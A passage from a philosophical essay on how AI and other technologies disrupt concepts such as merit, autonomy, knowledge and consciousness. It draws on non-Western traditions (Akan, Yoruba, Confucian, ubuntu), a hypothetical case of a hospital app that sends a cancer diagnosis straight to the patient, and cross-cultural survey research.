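The Crow still understood what counting coups had been, and Plenty Coups could explain it to his biographer. They knew all the facts and could apply the concept correctly, but they could no longer use it to decide whom to honour or how to live. This is one of the clearest examples of a concept becoming inapt. HONEST in a town of liars is different, because anybody there could start telling the truth tomorrow. Conquest and the loss of the buffalo made the Crow concept inapt by destroying a whole way of life, and no consumer technology has yet had a comparable effect.

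The Point's editorial argues that the same could happen to MERIT. If machines offer to do or share every task, a young person who insists on writing her own essays may come to look like someone who prefers a typewriter. People would then stop taking pride in work as their own and would care only whether it served its purpose. This could happen to love letters too, and the editorial asks what would be left of romantic love if nobody could explain why a lover should write his own.

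Complaints about cheating don't show that this is happening. A teacher who is angry that a chatbot wrote a student's essay is using MERIT in the ordinary way. Chess also suggests that the concept can survive. Computers have played better than the world champion since the 1990s, but people still admire strong players and despise those who secretly consult a machine. They can do this because the rules of chess exclude outside help. Offices seldom have such rules, and their customers mostly want a good report, so MERIT could fade much faster there.

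The editorial's proposals are consistent with this. It recommends public debate about where AI belongs, and places where people think and write without it, such as reading groups and some college classrooms. The aim is to preserve these concepts while people still use them. A college that explains its rules and lets students argue about them would also avoid most of Kitsik's objection.

But as with CHASTITY, one can ask whether losing the concept would matter. The Point answers this best for DELIBERATION, because people who could no longer deliberate together could not decide which of their other concepts to keep. The answer is weaker for MERIT, The Point's main example. People have long argued about whether rewarding merit is fair, and they could still deliberate if they decided to honour something else.

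Van de Poel's account also lends some support to preserving concepts. He thinks that flexible generic concepts are harder to disrupt than specific ones, but that disrupting them has much greater effects because other concepts depend on them. He therefore asks whether societies should sometimes limit a technology to protect a concept. One reason to consider such limits is that if people stopped using AUTONOMY and later regretted it, they could not simply reintroduce it, for the same reasons that nobody can redesign it now.

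## Western concepts and AI's effects in other societies

People can protect a concept from a technology only if they have that concept. Most philosophers who study how technologies disrupt concepts work in Europe or North America and start from the concepts of their own tradition. If they assume everyone shares those concepts, they may report a disruption where other people notice none, or overlook a harm that would be obvious to someone with different concepts. Their survey questions may also change meaning in translation.

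Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues point out in their *Introduction* to *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (2023) that something is disruptive only relative to a society, a practice or a conceptual framework. Hopster and colleagues observe that the robots that seem both ALIVE and LIFELESS would hardly unsettle a community with animist beliefs, which already thinks that artefacts can act. They also say that legal rights for rivers disrupt Western ideas of legal personhood but fit easily with Māori ways of thinking about people and their environment. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though, because English law had already treated companies as persons for centuries.

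Social media provide an example of a harm that researchers can miss. European philosophers have worried that foreigners can now join a country's political debates. In many African countries, these debates take place on platforms owned by foreign companies that national institutions can do little to restrain. Van de Poel and colleagues argue that the disruption of the public sphere looks much larger from these countries.

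*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey that asked people in many countries how generative AI should depict their cultures. Participants in different countries understood the word "culture" differently, which the researchers noticed because culture was their subject. A survey that used such a word in passing could easily mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in opinion.

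Van de Poel and colleagues recommend two remedies. Philosophers can keep a Western concept such as PUBLIC SPHERE but use another society's experience to judge how large a disruption is, as in the example of social media. They can also ask what a technology does to concepts that Western philosophers don't use, which is harder because they first have to find out what those concepts are.

### Thinking it through in Akan

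The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu spent much of his career studying the use of Western concepts to describe African thought. He finished his philosophy degree in Ghana in 1958 without hearing the phrase "African philosophy". Missionaries and anthropologists had written about African thought, but they used European languages and European distinctions, such as natural versus supernatural and religious versus secular. They seldom asked whether the people they described made these distinctions. Wiredu called for "conceptual decolonisation", which means examining such categories before using them and keeping those that hold up under examination.

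Wiredu tests a claim by asking how one would say it in one's own language. The Belgian missionary Placide Tempels had reported that for Africans "being is force and force is being". Wiredu tried to put this into Akan, his first language, and could not, because Akan has no verb for simply existing. The nearest expression, *wo ho*, means to be there, at some place, so the listener expects to hear where. The Akan therefore could not have held the view as Tempels stated it, whatever he had noticed among the Bantu speakers he knew.

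The test also applies to European philosophy. Descartes argued "I think, therefore I am", then claimed that this "I" was a mind with no location. In Akan the conclusion would be "I am there, somewhere", which gives the "I" a location when Descartes wanted to leave that open. According to *Decolonise Philosophy* (2017), Wiredu concluded that if Descartes had tried to state the argument in a West African language, people would have seen almost at once that it was invalid. Wiredu also held that the correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it corresponds to the facts, becomes a tautology in Akan. Akan speakers use the same phrase, roughly "what is so", for both truth and fact.

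We can't yet infer that Descartes was wrong, because Akan may just lack a useful verb. Wiredu accepted this, and said that one must then look for considerations that speakers of any language can assess. Quansah, in an article whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, doubts that theorising in African languages can achieve as much as Wiredu hoped, and examines Wiredu's attempt to show that the Akan conception of mind is better than Descartes's. Even Taiwo (2022), in *Against Decolonisation*, does not object strongly to the claim that the language in which people learn philosophy influences how they think about it.

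Wiredu listed dozens of English words that he thought did not translate into Akan, including "knowledge", "belief", "person", "freedom" and "responsibility", which philosophers often use to discuss AI. He also cited research by Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo on Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. On their account, Yoruba speakers use *mọ̀*, the usual translation of "know", for what they have witnessed and understood for themselves. They use *gbàgbọ́*, the usual translation of "believe", for what they have only heard from others, however good the source.

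By that standard, nobody knows anything merely because a chatbot said it, even if the chatbot is always right. Sophie Huiberts, who accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because a computer had checked it, would not know that the conjecture is false. Suppose pollsters in Lagos ask people whether they know the things AI tells them. If most say no, the pollsters may report that Nigerians distrust AI, when the respondents were only using *mọ̀* correctly. But Hallen and Sodipo relied on conversations with traditional healers in one region, so we can't assume that tens of millions of Yoruba speakers all use the word as those healers did.

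### Mrs Han's diagnosis

Suppose an AI system reads the scans of Mrs Han, a 76-year-old widow, and finds advanced cancer. Her hospital's app sends results straight to her phone, where a chatbot explains the treatments and asks her to choose one. Her son begs the doctor to stop the message. He wants the family to hear first and decide together how to tell her.

Someone who assesses the app by the usual concept of autonomy will ask whether Mrs Han receives accurate information, understands it, and is free from pressure. The app does well by these standards. The son looks like the problem, because although Mrs Han could choose to let him decide for her, he hasn't asked her.

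Kim (2025), in *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, explains that in Confucian culture people exist primarily as holders of family and social roles, with the duties those roles bring. A person's freedom is therefore inseparable from the well-being and harmony of the people close to her. The philosopher Ruiping Fan applied this view to medicine in 1997, contrasting a Western principle of autonomy, under which the patient decides for herself, with an East Asian principle, under which she should reach her decision in harmony with her family. Chinese law gives families some role in these decisions. Doctors must normally explain a serious treatment to the patient, but if that would be inappropriate, they explain it to close relatives and ask for their consent.

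This account reveals a fault in the app, which is that it addresses one user at a time. Mrs Han may read the message alone at midnight and choose a treatment before her son knows that she is ill. The app has then made it harder for him to fulfil his duty to help her. Nobody has interfered with her autonomy, so a researcher who looked only for losses of autonomy would find nothing wrong.

The son may have worse motives. He might stand to inherit her flat, or find it easier to manage a mother who doesn't know. Confucian writers can partly answer this worry. The *Classic of Filial Piety* teaches that a son must argue with a father who is about to do wrong, so family roles do not let the most powerful member do whatever he likes. But if the whole family agrees to keep the truth from Mrs Han, it is easier to explain what is wrong with that in terms of autonomy than in terms of harmony.

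Philosophers from southern Africa often start from ubuntu, which people usually explain with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In 1984 the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that in African traditions human beings become persons gradually, by taking on responsibilities in a community. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye objected that this view gave the community too large a role, and that people have rights regardless of how their community regards them.

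Suppose Mrs Han gets her diagnosis from the app, chooses a treatment and then spends her evenings talking to the chatbot. It is patient and well informed, she likes it, and she can switch it off. Her grandchildren visit less often because she no longer seems lonely. Van de Poel and colleagues argue that robots that crowd out human relationships can damage personhood as ubuntu philosophers understand it, because people cannot develop interdependent relationships with robots. On this view the grandchildren lose something too, because sitting with her would have made them better people. A patient satisfaction survey would not detect this loss, and neither would most surveys of grandchildren.

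Western philosophers who defend relational autonomy say that other people help to make someone autonomous, so their concept covers much of this. But they value relationships mainly for helping a person govern her own life. Suppose Mrs Han, with a clear head and under no pressure, wants neither her son's advice nor anyone's visits. A defender of relational autonomy would probably respect her choice. Fan could say that she is treating her children badly, and Menkiti that she is giving up part of what makes her a person.

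AUTONOMY remains apt despite this, because the concept still helps protect patients from other people's decisions. But someone who studies medical AI using only that concept will approve of some harmful products.

The share of patients who would side with the son also matters. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Of the Korean Americans, 47 per cent thought doctors should tell a patient about a cancer that had spread, compared with 87 per cent of the European Americans. Only 28 per cent of the Korean Americans thought the patient should decide about life support, compared with 65 per cent of the European Americans. Despite these differences, a doctor who assumed that every Korean American patient wanted protection from bad news would be wrong almost half the time.

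The hospital could address this by asking Mrs Han in advance how much she wants to know and who should decide. Many families would be happy with that, but it is not neutral, because it gives her the final say over who decides.

### Do people have different concepts?

Philosophers have tested KNOWLEDGE across cultures more thoroughly than any other concept discussed here, mostly with stories like Gettier's about people who are right by luck. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave American students a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that thieves have stolen the Buick and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The researchers asked the students whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

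Of 66 students with Western backgrounds, 74 per cent said that Bob only believed it. Most of the 23 students with East Asian backgrounds said that he really knew it, as did 61 per cent of another 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent. Some philosophers took this to show that their profession had mistaken a local concept of knowledge for a universal one.

The samples were very small. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the experiment and found no such difference, and so did Hamid Seyedsayamdost. In 2017 Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues reported that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States all tended to deny knowledge in cases of this kind. Many of the same researchers also ran a larger study, with thousands of participants at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages. At nearly every site, people were less willing to attribute knowledge to someone who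 was right by luck than to someone who was right in the ordinary way.

This is good evidence that people in many societies think luck matters to knowledge, as one would expect if Craig is right that they all need to pick out good informants. But it isn't evidence that they share the whole concept, because these experiments vary luck, while the Yoruba distinction concerns where a belief came from. A Yoruba speaker could agree with everyone else about Bob and still deny that anyone can know a fact from hearsay. The researchers also had to choose a word for "know" in each language, and some languages have several. Japanese, for example, has two common verbs for it.

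Studies of attitudes to AI provide less evidence about concepts. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses samples from 24 countries. It first groups respondents by their values and social position, leaving out their views on AI, and then looks for the values associated with a favourable view of AI in each group. It finds that favourable views can involve different mixtures of attitudes to progress, resources, institutions, authority and openness in different countries. Two countries with the same average score may therefore approve of AI for quite different reasons. But people can approve of something for different reasons while sharing the same concept of it, as neighbours often do.

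*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that users in ten countries fell into two clusters by how much they attributed human qualities to AI. These attributions tended to be stronger in countries culturally more distant from the United States (correlation 0.52). With only ten countries, though, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight.

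Samples from different countries may also differ in more than culture. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares the ethical principles that 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia wanted AI systems to follow. The Americans were 42 on average and the Chinese participants 32.5, so differences between the two groups could be generational. A study cited in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) strengthens this concern. It found that being young, male and well educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role. The paper adds that very little research has directly examined what people in different cultures want from AI.

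The researchers who compared the four countries checked that each person answered related questions consistently. Consistent answers show that the questions measure something, but people in China and Germany could each answer consistently while understanding the questions differently.

Even a large difference in behaviour may have nothing to do with concepts. Kim notes that during the pandemic some Western critics opposed restrictions on personal autonomy, while East Asian governments widely used tracking systems in the name of public safety. She then discusses how differently cultures conceive of the individual. But South Korea had rewritten its infectious disease law after a 2015 MERS outbreak that convinced many people that tracking saved lives. A country with a very individualistic culture might have done the same after the same outbreak.

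### After "consciousness"

Herman Cappelen, who thinks that people can revise any concept, is now exploring what would happen if philosophers gave up a central one, consciousness. The Berggruen Institute's *After 'Consciousness'* describes his project, which began with a workshop in Hong Kong in January 2026. Participants set aside the word "consciousness" when they talk about AI and see whether other vocabularies work better. They also consider what non-Western philosophy could contribute.

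Cappelen argues that "consciousness", as philosophers use it, has no clear meaning. In 1974 Thomas Nagel explained it by saying that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. Cappelen thinks that Nagel misused an ordinary phrase and that later philosophers built on it. If he is right, the question "Can AIs be conscious?" has no answer. He would replace it with questions from particular scientific theories, such as whether a system represents its own states.

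Others at the workshop proposed their own replacements. Keith Frankish suggested talking about patterns of reactivity, the measurable ways a system's parts respond together to a stimulus. Machery cited evidence that ordinary people use the concept of consciousness mainly to decide what deserves moral concern. He would replace it with CARING, the capacity to keep track of things that matter, approach or avoid them, and learn from success and failure. He thinks language models may already care, by this definition, to a very limited extent.

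Machery's own evidence creates a difficulty for his proposal. He reports that people who ask whether something is conscious want to know if it has genuine feelings. Someone who wonders whether her AI companion really likes her will not be satisfied to hear that it pursues goals and learns from its mistakes, and she will still need a word for what she is asking about. Matti Eklund described a related difficulty at the workshop. When we try to imagine from the inside something different from consciousness but just as valuable, we only imagine an unfamiliar kind of consciousness.

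These replacements would not make the vocabulary less Western, because they come from the same science and philosophy as the concept they replace. Song Bing of the Berggruen Institute said that the concept of consciousness as an individual's inner world first appeared in print in 1690, in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where Locke used it to explain what makes someone the same person over time. The Upanishads treat a person's inner world as less real than Atman, a self that is also cosmic. Daoist texts connect mental activity with the body and with nature, and Confucian texts recommend reflection as a way to become a better person rather than to study experience. Song concluded that the concept arose from particular historical and cultural circumstances.

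The date is a little late, because the English philosopher Ralph Cudworth was writing about consciousness in 1678. More importantly, the history of a concept doesn't determine how widely it applies. People everywhere breathed oxygen long before chemists in eighteenth-century Europe introduced the concept.

Another talk raises doubts about Song's conclusion. Amit Chaturvedi, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, discussed early Yogācāra, a school of Indian Buddhism whose main thinkers lived more than a thousand years before Locke. He argued that they regarded what we call conscious experience as an illusion that the mind constructs, much as some Western philosophers do now. If he is right, they must have had a concept close enough to ours to deny that anything satisfied it. On his reading, they still kept the concept as a practical tool for explaining suffering and how to end it. Some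 of the best support for keeping the concept that Cappelen wants to abandon therefore comes from a non-Western tradition.

### East, West and other large blocks

That example should make us suspicious of general claims about what "the East" thinks. Two East Asian philosophers disagree about AI companions. Wang Xiaowei suspects that an AI companion would lack a certain honesty even if it did everything a lover does. Kim writes that it may not matter much whether a robot's emotions are authentic, since we can never be sure of other people's emotions either. At the Hong Kong workshop, Lu Qiaoying, a philosopher at Peking University, argued that AI mirrors human consciousness and is not a new subject. She drew on the philosophy of biology, comparing AI with DNA, which has meaning only within a living system.

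Marchiori and Sta. Maria compare Plato and Confucius on goodness. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks for the one thing that makes all pious acts pious, and refuses to accept examples. Confucius gave his students different answers when they asked about *ren*, or goodness. He told Sima Niu, who talked too much, that a good person is slow to speak, and he told Fan Chi to care for others. Marchiori and Sta. Maria add in a note that leaving goodness without a single definition is not peculiar to China. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that whatever definition of "good" anyone proposes, people can still sensibly ask whether the things that meet it are good.

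Wiredu was equally wary of speaking for Africa. His failure to translate Tempels showed something about Akan, but he said it did not show that other Africans could not hold the view. According to Africa Is Country's *Kwasi Wiredu's golden rule* (2022), he characteristically broke a culture down into particular traditions, beliefs and phrases and judged each on its merits. Hopster and colleagues admit that they don't know how to draw the boundaries of a community's conceptual scheme. Researchers who sort survey respondents by nationality have already assumed that these boundaries match national ones.

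### Davidson's argument

In 1974 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely different conceptual scheme makes no sense. He thought that we can recognise sounds as a language only if we can interpret the speakers, which requires assuming that most of their beliefs are true. If we can translate most of what they say, we share most of their concepts. Davidson noted that Benjamin Lee Whorf, the linguist who claimed that Hopi speakers see the world differently, had used English to explain how.

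This argument doesn't remove the worry about Western concepts, which requires only that a few important words have no close equivalent. Wiredu himself rejected relativism, citing humans' shared biology and the fact that they do communicate. In *Can Philosophy Be Intercultural?* he argues that a single language can contain several incompatible conceptual frameworks, which is why he could explain Akan thought in English. He also insists that philosophical claims are about everyone, so a Chinese or French philosopher is entitled to disagree with the Akan saying that the creator created death and death killed him. He objects only to people who assume that all philosophy worth discussing is Western.

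A more modest objection is that people everywhere share concepts such as AUTONOMY and GOOD, and differ only in their local conceptions of them. Marchiori and Sta. Maria leave open whether Plato and Confucius had different concepts or different conceptions. Fan's view of medical decisions is also hard to classify. He calls both of his principles "principles of autonomy", which suggests two conceptions of a single concept. But if someone said that Mrs Han acted autonomously because her whole family agreed on her treatment, many English speakers would suspect that the speaker was using the word in a different sense.

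Davidson concluded that we often can't separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs, which is a reason not to expect an answer in every case. In one of his examples, your friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat with its smaller mast in a different position. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You choose the interpretation that makes better sense of the other things he says. If Davidson is right, nobody can insist either that Fan has a different concept or that he has only a different conception. A pollster doesn't need to know which it is, because if people in two countries understand "autonomy" differently, for whatever reason, she can't compare their answers without asking further questions.

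The remaining disagreement is about what to do after discovering that other people think with different concepts. In *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, O'Madagain (2019) argues that it is often not enough to learn to interpret those concepts and then go on thinking as before. He holds that some concepts are objectively better than others because they lead to beliefs that are both more likely to be true and more informative. If another group's concepts are better in this way, he argues, we should adopt them in our own thinking, even if we are not used to thinking with them. If we refuse out of prejudice against the group, we do its members an injustice.

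The choice of concept can be a practical matter. If researchers who use the ubuntu concept of a person better predict which families will drift apart when care robots arrive, then researchers in Stockholm should use it too. O'Madagain's standard is less helpful for deciding whether Mrs Han or her son should hear the diagnosis first, because the doctor and the son could agree on every prediction about what would happen in either case and still disagree about who should be told first.
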